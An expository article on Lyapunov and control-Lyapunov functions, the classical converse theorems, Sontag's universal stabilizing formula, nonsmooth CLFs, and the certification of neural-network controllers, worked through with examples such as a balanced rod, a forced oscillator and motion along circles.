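# Lyapunov functions and controllability to the origin: the classical equivalences and the certification of learned controllers

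## What it means to steer a system to the origin, and how an energy-like function proves it

A Lyapunov function is a function of a system's state that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at one chosen state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. A system that has one settles at the chosen state. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the idea in 1892 for systems that run by themselves. Control theorists later extended it to systems with an input, such as the torque of a motor, by asking whether some choice of input can make the function fall. In 1983 the Rutgers mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved that such a function exists exactly when suitable inputs can steer the system to the chosen state. Engineers now use these functions to try to prove that a controller computed by a neural network is stable.

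### A rod balanced by a motor

Balancing a broom on an open palm is a control problem, and Sontag (1998), in *Mathematical Control Theory*, begins with a mechanical version of it: a rod that swings about a pivot, with a motor at the pivot. Write φ for the tilt of the rod from upright and φ' for the rate at which the tilt changes. Without friction, and in convenient units,

φ'' = sin φ + u,

where u is the torque of the motor and the sine term is the pull of gravity. The rod with its motor is the plant, the engineers' word for whatever the controller acts on. Its state x is the pair (φ, φ'), its input is u, and like every plant in continuous time it has the form x' = f(x, u). When the rod stands upright and at rest, and the motor is off, it stays there, so this state is an equilibrium. By convention the coordinates put the target equilibrium at the origin, x = 0.

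A policy (also called a controller, or feedback) is a rule u = k(x) that sets the input from the current state. Applying a policy gives the closed loop, x' = f(x, k(x)), which has no free input. The obvious policy for the rod is to push against the lean, u = −aφ, but Sontag shows that this fails for every value of a. If a is below 1, the motor is too weak and the rod falls from almost every start. If a is above 1, the torque keeps pushing the rod toward the vertical even when it is already moving that way, so the rod overshoots and swings back and forth forever. Adding a term that opposes the rod's velocity fixes this. Under u = −aφ − bφ', with a above 1 and b positive, the rod comes to rest upright.

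An input can also be computed in advance, without a policy. For small tilts sin φ is nearly φ, and in that simplified model a rod that starts at tilt 1 with velocity −2 comes upright under the torque u(t) = 3e^(−2t). Its tilt at time t is e^(−2t). But if the starting velocity differs at all from −2, the rod falls, because this torque, unlike one set by a policy, does not respond to the rod's actual state.

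Many closed loops converge to the origin only from some starting states, and the set of those states is the region of attraction. For the closed loop x' = −x + x³, whose state is a single number, this region is the interval between −1 and 1. States inside the interval converge to 0, the two end points stay fixed, and states beyond them diverge to infinity.

### Arriving and converging

A plant is controllable to the origin if, from every state, some input signal brings the state exactly to the origin in finite time. It is asymptotically controllable if, from every state, some input signal makes the state converge to the origin. When the state starts near the origin, that signal must also stay bounded and keep the state from making large excursions. Asymptotic stability is a property of a closed loop, where feedback already determines the input. It means that states that start near the origin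 stay near it and converge to it.

Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, an expository paper, puts "stay near" and "converge" into a single inequality,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) for all t ≥ 0.

|x| is the distance of the state from the origin. The function β(r, t) is continuous. For each fixed t, it rises from zero without limit as r grows, and for each fixed r, it falls to zero as t goes to infinity. The inequality therefore keeps every later state within β(|x(0)|, 0) of the origin, a bound that goes to zero as the starting state approaches the origin. It also forces the state to converge to the origin over time. A closed loop is asymptotically stable from all states if all its paths satisfy the inequality with the same β. A plant is asymptotically controllable if there are a fixed β and a fixed nondecreasing function σ such that, for every starting state, some input signal whose size never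 exceeds σ(|x(0)|) produces a path that satisfies the inequality.

The cap on the input is a convention that rules out inputs that blow up near the target. Lai and Motta (2021) drop this cap in *Converse Lyapunov Theorems for Control Systems with Unbounded Controls*, because only unbounded, vibrating inputs can stabilise some mechanical systems. Under conditions on how fast f grows with the input, they recover the same link between controllability and energy-like functions.

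A system can be asymptotically controllable without being controllable to the origin, and the reverse is also possible. If the plant is x' = −x and the input has no effect on it, the state at time t is e^(−t) x(0), which converges to zero but never reaches it unless it started there. This plant is asymptotically controllable, with β(r, t) = re^(−t), but it is not controllable to the origin. A dial whose motor can turn the pointer only clockwise, with twelve o'clock as the target, is controllable to the origin because the motor can bring the pointer exactly there from any position in finite time. It is not asymptotically controllable, because a pointer that starts just past twelve has to travel almost the whole circle, which is a large excursion from a nearby start.

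Both hold for the rod in the small-tilt model. Under the braking policy, the rod only approaches the upright position. Sontag also designs a computer controller that measures the state at regular intervals, holds the torque constant between measurements, and brings tilt and velocity exactly to zero after two intervals.

### The damped spring

With Lyapunov's method, we can show that a closed loop x' = F(x) converges without solving its equations. The method uses a function V of the state that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. By the chain rule, V changes along a path at the rate ∇V(x)·F(x), the dot product of its gradient and the velocity, which depends only on the current state. If this rate is negative at every state other than the origin, V is a Lyapunov function for that closed loop.

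Sontag's example is a weight on a spring with friction. With x₁ for the displacement and x₂ for the velocity,

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂.

The natural candidate is the physical energy, ½(x₁² + x₂²). Its rate of change is −x₂², which is not quite good enough: at each turning point of the swing the velocity is zero, and for that instant the energy stands still. (A refinement known as LaSalle's invariance principle can still draw the conclusion, with an extra argument that no path stays where the rate is zero.) Sontag uses instead

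V = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂².

Completing the square turns this into (x₂ + x₁/2)² + (5/4)x₁², so V is positive away from the origin. Its gradient is (3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), and the rate of change is

V' = (3x₁ + x₂)x₂ + (x₁ + 2x₂)(−x₁ − x₂) = −x₁² − x₂².

All the mixed terms cancel, and V falls at every state except the origin, turning points included.

The calculation also yields an explicit β. V lies between 0.69|x|² and 1.81|x|², so V' = −|x|² is at most −0.55V. Hence V decays at least as fast as e^(−0.55t), and |x(t)| ≤ 1.62 |x(0)| e^(−0.27t). The exact solution decays like e^(−0.5t), at nearly twice the rate. Bounds from a Lyapunov function are often loose in this way, but a single bound holds for every initial state.

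### Why a falling V forces convergence

A sublevel set of V is the set of states where V is at most some number ρ. For the spring, it is a tilted ellipse and its interior. Suppose a sublevel set is closed and bounded, and V' is negative everywhere in it except at the origin. A path that starts inside cannot leave, since V would have to rise above ρ. Along the path, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c.

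If c were positive, the path would stay in the shell where V lies between c and ρ. That shell is closed and bounded and does not contain the origin, so V' has a maximum on it, which is some negative number −m. V would then decrease at a rate of at least m and drop below c after a time of at most (ρ − c)/m, which contradicts the choice of c. So c is zero, and V can approach zero within the set only if the state approaches the origin. Paths that start close enough to the origin also stay near it, because they cannot leave a sublevel set they start in, and any ball around the origin contains a small enough sublevel set.

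Sublevel sets matter in practice because people usually check the sign of V' over a region of convenient shape. Suppose someone has checked it for the spring only on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. This check proves convergence from the largest sublevel set inside the square, the ellipse V ≤ 5/6, which covers about 59% of the square. It does not prove convergence from the corners. At (1, 1), for example, the displacement is growing, so the path immediately leaves the square and enters states that nobody has checked. A function V together with a proof that the conditions hold at every state of a stated region is a certificate, and the ellipse is the certified region. The spring converges from every state, so a certified region can be much smaller than the region of attraction.

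### From Lyapunov to the converse theorems

A Lyapunov function is enough to prove stability. Whether every stable system has one is a separate question. If some do not, a search for one could be hopeless even though the system is stable. Lyapunov answered the question for linear systems. The survey *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) traces the general answer through the following decades. Persidskii proved the first general converse theorem, for the weaker property that paths which start near the origin stay near it. In 1949, José Luis Massera proved one for asymptotic stability.

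Massera's construction is short enough to give in full. From a state x, follow the path of the closed loop for all future time and add up its distance from the origin, after a suitable rescaling α:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|x(τ)|) dτ, where x(0) = x.

As the state moves along the path, the integral no longer includes the part already travelled, so V falls at the rate α(|x|). The spring's V is this integral with α(r) = r². Its odd-looking coefficients make it equal to the squared distance from the origin, integrated over time until the weight comes to rest.

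The rescaling matters when convergence is slow. On x' = −x³ the state shrinks only like 1/√(2t), and the integral of x² is infinite. With α(r) = r⁴, the integral of α(|x|) is finite and equals x²/2, whose rate of change is −x⁴. Much of Massera's proof goes into showing that a suitable α always exists.

The 1949 theorem required f to be continuously differentiable and gave a V that was too. In 1956 Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil separately showed that f need only be continuous and that V can be smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order. Kurzweil also allowed several paths to leave the same state, using the largest of their integrals in place of Massera's single one. His theorem also covers closed loops that converge only from part of the state space, and it gives a V on the whole region of attraction.

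Much of the literature was in Russian and reached English readers through a burst of translations around 1960, which *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* tentatively connects with Sputnik. In the same decade, Emilio Roxin distinguished strong stability, where all solutions from a state behave well, from weak stability, where at least one does. Weak stability is the relevant notion for a plant with a free input, because the input can be chosen to select the plant's path.

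### A function for the plant

A control-Lyapunov function, or CLF, has the same shape as a Lyapunov function, but V need not fall by itself. At every state other than the origin there must be some input u, of a size bounded in terms of |x|, for which

∇V(x)·f(x, u) < 0.

V must also grow without limit far from the origin if it is to cover the whole state space.

The rod shows what the condition asks for. The sum of squares φ² + φ'² does not satisfy it. Its rate of change is 2φ'(φ + sin φ + u), and whenever the rod is momentarily at rest this is zero, whatever the motor does. Sontag meets the same failure with a hanging pendulum and, after what he describes as some trial and error, arrives at

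V = 2φ² + 2φφ' + φ'².

For the upright rod, the rate of change of this V is (4φ + 2φ')φ' + 2(φ + φ')(sin φ + u). If φ + φ' is not zero, a large enough torque of the right sign makes this expression negative. If φ + φ' is zero, the torque and gravity terms vanish, leaving −2φ'², which is negative except at the origin. So V is a CLF for the rod, provided the motor can supply the torque.

For the same rod, the policy u = −3φ − 2φ' makes V change at the rate −k(φ² + φφ') − 2φ'², where k = 6 − 2(sin φ)/φ. This rate is negative away from the origin as long as k lies between 0 and 8, and here k stays between 4 and 6.5. V is therefore a Lyapunov function for this closed loop and certifies the policy. Under u = −2φ, the policy without a brake, V rises each time the rod passes the vertical. No other function can certify this policy either, because the quantity φ² + cos φ − 1 + ½φ'² is positive away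 from the origin and stays constant along every path, so the rod never settles. The policy u = −2φ − ½φ' has a weak brake and does bring the rod to rest, but V still rises at the vertical. By Massera's theorem, this closed loop has a Lyapunov function other than V.

The plant and the function V were the same in all three cases. A CLF shows that some controller can steer the plant to the origin, while a Lyapunov function for a closed loop shows that the particular controller in that loop does so. A CLF for an aircraft therefore doesn't, by itself, prove anything about a neural network that flies it. If a particular V doesn't decrease under a policy, the policy may still steer the plant to the origin.

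In *The Stabilization Problem*, Rifford explains a simple way to get a CLF for a plant from a stabilizing policy. If a continuous policy makes the closed loop asymptotically stable, Kurzweil's theorem supplies a smooth Lyapunov function for that closed loop. A CLF only requires that some input make it decrease at each state, and the policy provides such an input, so this function is a CLF for the plant. Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that, for plants in which the input enters linearly, a smooth CLF also yields a continuous stabilizing policy.

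Sontag's theorem of the same year assumes only a suitable input signal from each state, not a policy. It establishes that a plant is asymptotically controllable if and only if it has a continuous CLF. This V may have creases, where it has no gradient, and at those states the condition uses a generalised slope instead. The theorem cannot require a smooth CLF, because some asymptotically controllable plants have none. By Rifford's argument, no continuous policy can stabilise those plants.

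None of these theorems helps anyone find V. Massera's integral covers the whole future of every path, and anyone who knew those paths would not need a Lyapunov function. The V in Sontag's proof is even harder to compute, because it is the least possible value of such an integral over all input signals. Sontag calls converse results "purely existential" and the search for V "more of an art than a science", a matter of physical insight and repeated guessing. People in other fields search for similar functions under different names. Sontag's examples include the position scores in game-playing programs and the "critics" in learning control, which are neural networks trained to estimate how well the system is doing.

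## A forced oscillator: from a smooth control-Lyapunov function to a controller

Take the friction away from the damped spring and add a motor that pushes the weight with a force u. The result is a forced oscillator,

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + u.

With the motor off, the weight swings forever. The policy u = −x₂ would stop it by putting the friction back, but Sontag, who uses this plant in *Stability and Stabilization*, asks the reader to pretend not to know that. The aim is to find a controller from the spring's old function V = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² alone. Its gradient is (3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), so along a path of the oscillator

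V' = (3x₁ + x₂)x₂ + (x₁ + 2x₂)(−x₁ + u) = −x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + (x₁ + 2x₂)u.

(Sontag's paper has a minus sign before the last term, which is a misprint.)

The force is multiplied by x₁ + 2x₂ in V'. Wherever this factor is not zero, a large enough force of the opposite sign makes V fall. On the line x₁ = −2x₂ the force has no effect on V', but the other terms add up to −4x₂² − 2x₂² + x₂² = −5x₂², which is negative except at the origin. So V is a CLF for the oscillator.

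We still need to pick a force at each state. One option is steepest descent, which applies whichever force of magnitude at most U makes V fall fastest. Because V' changes linearly with u, that force is always U or −U, and it switches sign as the state crosses the line x₁ = −2x₂. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, give reasons to avoid such jumps. With a smooth policy, the closed loop has exactly one path from each state, and a digital controller does not chatter (switch rapidly back and forth).

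### Artstein's theorem

The oscillator's equations have the form x' = f₀(x) + g(x)u, which is affine in the input u. By Artstein's theorem, such a plant has a smooth CLF if and only if some policy stabilizes it from all states and is smooth everywhere except possibly at the origin.

One half of the proof derives a CLF from the policy. Kurzweil's theorem gives a smooth Lyapunov function for the closed loop, and this function is also a CLF for the plant. This half of the proof does not require the plant to be affine.

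The other half does need the affine form. Let a(x) = ∇V(x)·f₀(x) be the rate at which V changes with the input off, and let b(x) = ∇V(x)·g(x) be the change in that rate per unit of input. Then V' = a + bu. If b is not zero, the inputs that make V fall are all those on one side of −a/b. If b is zero, the CLF condition forces a to be negative, so every input makes V fall. In both cases, the average of two inputs that make V fall also makes it fall. Artstein's original proof uses this property to blend inputs chosen near each state smoothly into one policy. It shows that a policy exists but gives no formula for it.

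Blending can fail when the plant is not affine. Rifford, in *On the Existence of Nonsmooth Control-Lyapunov Functions*, discusses the plant

x₁' = u₂u₃, x₂' = u₁u₃, x₃' = u₁u₂,

where the input vector (u₁, u₂, u₃) has length at most 1. The squared distance from the origin is a smooth CLF. If x₁ is positive, for example, the controller can set u₁ to zero and give u₂ and u₃ opposite signs, which lowers x₁ and leaves the other two coordinates alone. Reversing the signs of both u₂ and u₃ produces the same motion, so that input is good too. But the average of the two inputs is zero, and under zero input nothing moves. No continuous policy stabilizes this plant, because it fails a test known as Brockett's condition. Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, covers plants of this kind by allowing relaxed controls, which are mixtures of several inputs. A real controller can approximate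 a mixture by switching very fast among its parts.

### The universal formula

Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, replaced the blending with an explicit policy. For a plant with one input it is

k(x) = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b where b ≠ 0, and k(x) = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting it into V' = a + bu gives

V' = −√(a² + b⁴).

Away from the origin, a is negative wherever b is zero, so a and b are never both zero. V therefore decreases at every state except the origin, and the closed loop converges. The formula is universal in that the same expression works for every plant of this form and every smooth CLF, with only a and b changing.

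The division by b looks dangerous near the states where b is zero. Multiplying top and bottom by √(a² + b⁴) − a turns the formula into

k = −b³/(√(a² + b⁴) − a).

Near a state where b vanishes, a is negative and the denominator is close to 2|a|, so k passes smoothly through zero. At every other nonzero state, the original expression is smooth. This completes the proof of Artstein's theorem for one input, and Sontag's version for several inputs works the same way.

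The formula comes from a standard problem in optimal control. For a fixed state x, a and b can be treated as the constants of a one-dimensional plant z' = az + bv. The input that minimises the integral of v² + b²z² over all future time is v = kz, with the k above.

For the oscillator, a = −x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² and b = x₁ + 2x₂. The table compares the formula with the policy that imitates friction.

| State (x₁, x₂) | a | b | Force from the formula | V' | Force u = −x₂ | V' |
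|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | −0.414 | −1.414 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −2.56 | −4.12 | −1 | −1 |
| (2, −1) | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 1 | −5 |

At (1, 0) the weight is displaced and at rest. V would fall there even with the motor off, and the formula makes the motor push lightly toward the centre. At (0, 1) the weight is passing through the centre at full speed. V would rise there with the motor off, and the formula makes the motor brake more than twice as hard as friction would.

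A single V yields many policies. Hirschorn (2008) notes in *Lower Bounded Control-Lyapunov Functions* that Sontag's input is the only one that makes V fall at exactly the rate √(a² + b⁴), so a different target rate leads to a different policy. Half of Sontag's input also stabilizes the system, since it gives V' = ½(a − √(a² + b⁴)), which is still negative away from the origin. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (2026) places Sontag's formula in a family of stabilizing policies, one for each way of penalizing the input. Every member, including Sontag's formula, minimises some total cost over time, but the halved version does not.

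### Small inputs near the origin

The policy in Artstein's theorem is smooth except at the origin, where it may have to jump. A CLF V has the small control property if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that at each state with 0 < |x| < δ some input smaller than ε makes V decrease. A plant that is affine in the input has a smooth CLF with this property if and only if it has a stabilizing policy that is continuous at the origin and smooth elsewhere.

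If such a policy exists, with k(0) = 0, then close to the origin k(x) is the small input that the property requires. For the converse, Sontag shows that the universal formula is continuous at the origin whenever V has the property. Fix ε > 0. Since V has its minimum at the origin, its gradient vanishes there, so |b| < ε at nearby states. If a ≤ 0, then a + √(a² + b⁴) ≤ b², which gives |k| ≤ |b| < ε. If a > 0, the small control property gives an input u with |u| < ε and a + bu < 0, so a < ε|b|. Because a + √(a² + b⁴) is at most 2a + b², we then have |k| ≤ 2a/|b| + |b| < 3ε.

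The formula uses b⁴ under the root for this reason. With b² instead, V would still fall everywhere, but the policy could jump at the origin. Near the oscillator's origin, b shrinks in proportion to the distance from the origin, and a shrinks in proportion to the square of that distance. The b² version therefore applies a force of nearly one unit however close the weight is to rest, and the force changes direction across the line b = 0. At the state (0, 0.01), the b² version gives a force of −1.005, while the b⁴ version gives −0.0256.

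With b⁴, doubling the oscillator's state exactly doubles the force, so the policy is continuous at the origin. But the policy is not linear, because it applies no force at (2, −1), where a linear policy with the same values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would apply a force of 1.73. The policy therefore has no derivative at the origin.

Some plants have a smooth CLF but not the small control property. In x' = x + |x|u, the input has less effect as the state approaches zero. The function x² is a CLF, but it decreases only if the input is below −1 when x is positive and above 1 when x is negative, however close x is to the origin. A policy that applies −2 when x is positive and 2 when x is negative stabilizes the plant, giving x' = −x, but no continuous policy can stabilize it.

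The property can also disappear when the controller sets an input only indirectly. Rifford describes an example by Coron and Rosier, y' = y^(1/3) − z. If the controller can set z directly, setting z = 2y^(1/3) gives y' = −y^(1/3), and y converges to zero. If it can set only the rate at which z changes, z' = u, then near the origin, where y > z², the quantity y − z² cannot fall while |u| ≤ 1. A state starting there can reach the origin only with large inputs or by first moving away, so no continuous policy stabilizes the pair.

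### A plant that needs a cube root

The plant x' = x + u³ does have the small control property. With V = x²,

V' = 2x² + 2xu³,

and V falls whenever u has the opposite sign to x and |u| is greater than |x|^(1/3), a bound that goes to zero with x. The policy u = −(2x)^(1/3) gives x' = x − 2x = −x and stabilizes the plant from every state. The plant is not affine in u, but it is affine in w = u³, and the universal formula for w gives w = −(1 + √5)x. Taking the cube root to recover u leads to a policy of the same shape.

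The cube root has infinite slope at zero, and any stabilizing policy must be similarly steep there. At x = 0.001 the input must exceed 0.1, which is a hundred times the state, and at x = 0.000001 it must exceed 0.01, which is ten thousand times the state. Sontag proves in his textbook that no continuously differentiable policy can stabilize this plant. Near the origin such a policy is at most proportional to x, so u³ is negligible compared with x and the state drifts away.

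That theorem does not cover every neural network. A ReLU network, built from max(0, s), has kinks where it is not differentiable. A weaker assumption gives the same conclusion, with an explicit radius. The argument is derived from the definitions, not taken from the works cited.

A policy has Lipschitz constant L if |k(x) − k(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all states x and y. If k(0) were not zero, the state would move off the origin at once, so assume that k(0) = 0. Then |k(x)| ≤ L|x|, and for positive x

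x' = x + k(x)³ ≥ x − L³x³ = x(1 − L³x²).

The right-hand side is positive when 0 < x < L^(−3/2), and the mirror-image inequality holds for negative x. Every state with 0 < |x| < L^(−3/2) therefore moves away from the origin. For L = 10 this radius is about 0.032. Under the policy u = −10x, for example, a state that starts near zero moves outward and settles at about 0.032 or −0.032, where the input balances the drift.

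Ordinary networks have a finite L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a standard bound for networks whose activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1, as ReLU and tanh do. For these networks, L is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Three layers, each with spectral norm 5, give L ≤ 125, and such a network fails at every nonzero state within 0.0007 of the origin. Larger weights can shrink this region, but no finite weights can eliminate it, so no amount of training will make a ReLU or tanh network stabilize x' = x + u³ exactly.

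An engineer might well accept an error of 0.0007, but a certificate of convergence to the origin would still be false. Changing the last step removes the problem. If the network computes 2x and the last step takes the cube root and changes the sign, the result is exactly the policy −(2x)^(1/3).

### Learning the function and the formula

The forced oscillator poses no such difficulty, because u = −x₂ stabilizes it and a ReLU network can compute that policy exactly, as max(0, −x₂) − max(0, x₂). Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, restrict themselves to plants that a linear policy u = −Kx can stabilize near the origin. They train networks to supply a candidate V and a desired rate of decrease κ(x), and they add to the linear policy a correction modelled on Sontag's formula. For one input, the controller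 is

u = −Kx − b·max(0, h)/(b² + ε), where h = a − bKx + κ.

The correction switches on only where the linear policy fails to make V fall at the rate κ. The small constant ε, set to 0.1 in the experiments, prevents division by zero but weakens the correction. Substitution gives V' = −κ + εh/(b² + ε) wherever the correction is on, so V can rise at states where b is small. Very close to the origin the linear part dominates, and Pauli and Barreau prove convergence there with a separate quadratic function. On a grid of states for one of their two test plants, the only points where the learned V did not fall were near the origin. A proof of convergence from every state would have to show that all such points lie in the region where the quadratic function proves convergence. Pauli and Barreau leave formal verification to future work.

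Their experiments also show how much the inputs from Sontag's universal formula depend on the choice of V. The test plant was the Van der Pol oscillator, a spring whose friction is negative at small displacements, so it starts swinging by itself. When a learned V replaced one worked out by hand, the peak input rose from 41.8 to 167 and the median input energy from 12.1 to 396. The formula steered the plant to the origin from all 24 test states with either V. Pauli and Barreau's own controller also succeeded from all 24, and the version with the lowest peak input needed 28.7.

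Mestres and colleagues start from known functions and use a network only to compute the input. They extend the formula to several conditions aᵢ + bᵢu < 0 at once, for example that V must fall and that the state must stay clear of an obstacle. Their policy picks the u that satisfies all the conditions and minimises the sum of the terms

(|bᵢ|² + |u|²)/(−2(aᵢ + bᵢu)).

A term grows when the input is large or when its condition is close to failing. With one condition and one input, the minimiser is Sontag's formula. With more conditions, the minimiser has no closed-form expression, so a network was trained on 25,113 precomputed solutions.

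The experiment used a point in the plane that moves with whatever velocity the controller chooses, x' = u, among three round obstacles. Under the network, the point avoided the obstacles but reached only a small neighbourhood of the origin. When a solver started from the network's output and computed the minimiser more accurately at each state, the point converged to the origin. The network probably fell short because its error does not vanish at the origin, while the correct input does, so the error is larger than the input nearby. The Lipschitz limit does not explain the difference, since without the obstacles the linear policy u = −x would be enough. Adding a final layer that moves the network's output onto the set of inputs satisfying the conditions also restored convergence, but the resulting policy is no longer smooth.

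## Motion along circles: a system with no smooth control-Lyapunov function

The universal formula turns a smooth CLF into a policy, so it is no help with a plant that has no smooth CLF. Artstein found a simple plant of this kind, with two state variables and one input:

x₁' = (x₁² − x₂²)u, x₂' = 2x₁x₂u.

The distance from the origin is r = √(x₁² + x₂²). The chain rule shows that x₂/r² is constant and that x₁/r² changes at the rate −u. If x₂/r² = 1/D, then x₁² + x₂² = Dx₂, which describes a circle of diameter |D| that passes through the origin and has its centre on the x₂-axis. Every state off the x₁-axis lies on exactly one of these circles and can never leave it. A state on the x₁-axis stays on that axis. The input sets only the speed and direction of travel, and the state stands still when u = 0.

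The distance r from the origin changes at the rate r' = x₁ru, so u = −1 to the right of the x₂-axis and u = 1 to the left of it always bring the state closer. After time t the distance is at most r(0)/√(1 + r(0)²t²), which goes to zero, so the plant is asymptotically controllable. It is not controllable to the origin, because r can reach zero only if x₁/r² becomes infinite, and a bounded input cannot cause that in finite time.

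### Why a continuous policy gets stuck

At the state (1, 0) the equations reduce to x₁' = u, x₂' = 0, so a stabilizing policy k must be negative there. They reduce to the same equations at (−1, 0), so k must be positive there. If k is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere on any path that joins the two states and avoids the origin, and a plant in that state never moves. Sontag uses this argument to show that no continuous policy can stabilize the plant. The argument still holds if k jumps at the origin, since the path avoids the origin. Rifford applies the same reasoning to each circle and finds a rest point on every one.

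The plant is affine in the input, so by Artstein's theorem it has no smooth CLF. Rifford also proves this directly. A smooth V that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere has a maximum on each circle, at some state other than the origin. At that state the gradient of V is perpendicular to the circle, while every available velocity points along the circle. V' is therefore zero for every input, and V is not a CLF. Brockett's condition does not rule out a smooth CLF here, because this plant satisfies it, unlike the three-input plant of the previous section.

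### A function with a ridge

The proof assumes that V is flat at its highest point on the circle. A function with a sharp peak there escapes it. Sontag gives one that Gerardo Lafferriere and he published in 1993:

V = r²/(r + |x₁|).

To find how fast V falls, take a state to the right of the x₂-axis and set u = −1. Then r' = −x₁r and x₁' = x₂² − x₁², and the denominator s = r + x₁ changes at the rate

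s' = −x₁r + r² − 2x₁² = (r + x₁)(r − 2x₁) = s(r − 2x₁).

The quotient rule gives

V' = 2rr'/s − r²s'/s² = −2x₁r²/s − r²(r − 2x₁)/s = −r³/(r + |x₁|).

By symmetry, u = 1 gives the same rate on the left. Since |x₁| is at most r, the rate is at most −r²/2, which is the bound in Sontag's survey. This bound requires |x₁| to be outside the square root. If |x₁| were under the root, V would still decrease, but only at a rate of about r/2 near the x₂-axis, which violates the bound when r exceeds 1.

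On a circle of diameter D in the upper half-plane, V equals D·tan(θ/2) on the right-hand side, where θ is the angle between the x₁-axis and the line from the origin to the state. V on the left-hand side is the mirror image. V rises from zero at the origin to D at the top of the circle, where it has a corner. Across the whole plane, these corners form a ridge along the x₂-axis, near which V is close to |x₂| − |x₁|. From a state on the ridge, moving either way along the circle decreases V immediately.

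### Slopes at a crease

V has no gradient on the ridge, so the CLF condition ∇V(x)·f(x, u) < 0 makes no sense there. Sontag replaces the gradient with proximal subgradients. A vector ζ is a proximal subgradient of V at x if, for some number σ and all y near x,

V(y) ≥ V(x) + ζ·(y − x) − σ|y − x|².

In other words, a downward-opening paraboloid with slope ζ at x fits under the graph of V and touches it there. Where V is smooth, the only such slope is the gradient. The function |x| on the line has a valley at 0, and every slope from −1 to 1 fits under it. The function −|x| has a peak at 0, and no slope fits, because any parabola touching the corner rises above the graph on at least one side.

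The generalised condition requires that, for each proximal subgradient ζ at x, some input u makes ζ·f(x, u) negative. It holds automatically on a ridge, where there are no proximal subgradients, but it can fail in a valley. For example, |x₁| + |x₂| has a valley along the x₂-axis. Just to the right of the top of a circle, moving left lowers this function, and just to the left, moving right lowers it. Some input therefore works at every nearby state that has a gradient, yet a controller that follows these inputs pushes the state to the top and traps it there. The function fails the proximal condition at the top because (0, 1) is a proximal subgradient there and the available velocities are horizontal, so the product is zero for every input.

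### The least total cost

By Sontag's theorem of 1983, asymptotic controllability is equivalent to having a continuous CLF, and subgradients make the CLF's decrease condition exact. There are a continuous function W, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and a nondecreasing function σ̄ such that at every state x ≠ 0, and for every proximal subgradient ζ of V at x, some input with |u| ≤ σ̄(|x|) gives

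ζ·f(x, u) ≤ −W(x).

The 1983 paper stated the decrease condition along whole paths and allowed mixtures of inputs. *Nonsmooth control-Lyapunov functions* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1995) restated the condition with a generalised directional derivative, and the subgradient version follows from that.

If such a V exists, then from every state some path makes V fall at least at the rate W, and that path converges to the origin. The harder half starts from controllability and has to produce V. Treat W(x) as the cost per unit of time of being at x, and let V(x) be the least total cost of getting from x to the origin:

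V(x) = inf ∫₀^∞ W(x(t)) dt,

over all input signals. W has to be small enough near the origin for the integral to be finite, which is the same problem that Massera solved by rescaling the distance.

Suppose that a cheapest path x(t) starts at x. After time t it has paid the integral of W up to t, and V(x(t)) is what remains to be paid. If ζ is a proximal subgradient at x, the definition with y = x(t) gives

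ζ·(x(t) − x) ≤ −∫₀^t W(x(s)) ds + σ|x(t) − x|².

We divide by t and let t go to zero. The left side tends to ζ·v, where v is the initial velocity, and the integral term tends to −W(x). The last term vanishes because |x(t) − x| shrinks at least as fast as t. So ζ·v ≤ −W(x). Rifford, in *Existence of Lipschitz and semiconcave control-Lyapunov functions*, carries out this step in full for the cost of reaching a small ball around the origin. The optimal path may switch infinitely fast between inputs, and v is then an average of several velocities f(x, u). An average of numbers cannot be lower than all of them, so at least one input satisfies the inequality too. It remains to prove that V is continuous and to adjust the cost so that low-cost paths do not need unbounded inputs.

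The circles give an example of such a V. If the input is limited to |u| ≤ 1 and the running cost is W = r³/(r + |x₁|), then Lafferriere and Sontag's function is the least total cost, because no input makes it fall faster than W and the best input makes it fall at exactly that rate. From the top of the circle of diameter 1, the running cost at time t is 1 − t/√(1 + t²), and its integral over all time is 1, which is V(0, 1). The ridge is the set of states from which the routes to the left and to the right have the same cost. Such ties are a common cause of creases in least-cost functions, which are called value functions in reinforcement learning.

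### Policies that jump

For the circles, the obvious policy based on V is u = −1 to the right of the x₂-axis, u = 1 to the left, and either value on the axis. *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization* (Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues, 1997) proved that every asymptotically controllable plant has a stabilizing policy if the policy may jump in this way. Together with the 1983 theorem, this means that every plant with a continuous CLF has a stabilizing policy. The result also holds when the target is a bounded set of states instead of a single point, as *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* notes before extending it to curved state spaces.

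The paths of the closed loop had to be defined first, because a differential equation whose right-hand side jumps may have no solution. In Sontag's example, a state x on the line moves left at speed 1 when x ≥ 0 and right at speed 1 when x < 0. A state that starts at 0 cannot stay there, because its velocity is −1, and it cannot move left, because the velocity at every point left of 0 is +1.

A common repair, due to Aleksei Filippov, allows the state to move with any average of the nearby velocities at points where the policy jumps. This allows too many solutions for stabilization. At the top of a circle the nearby velocities point in opposite directions, so zero is among their averages, and one Filippov solution stays at the top forever. A different policy would not solve the problem. Sontag notes that, for plants that are affine in the input, a policy that stabilizes in Filippov's sense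 exists only if there is also a stabilizing policy that is continuous everywhere except possibly at the origin.

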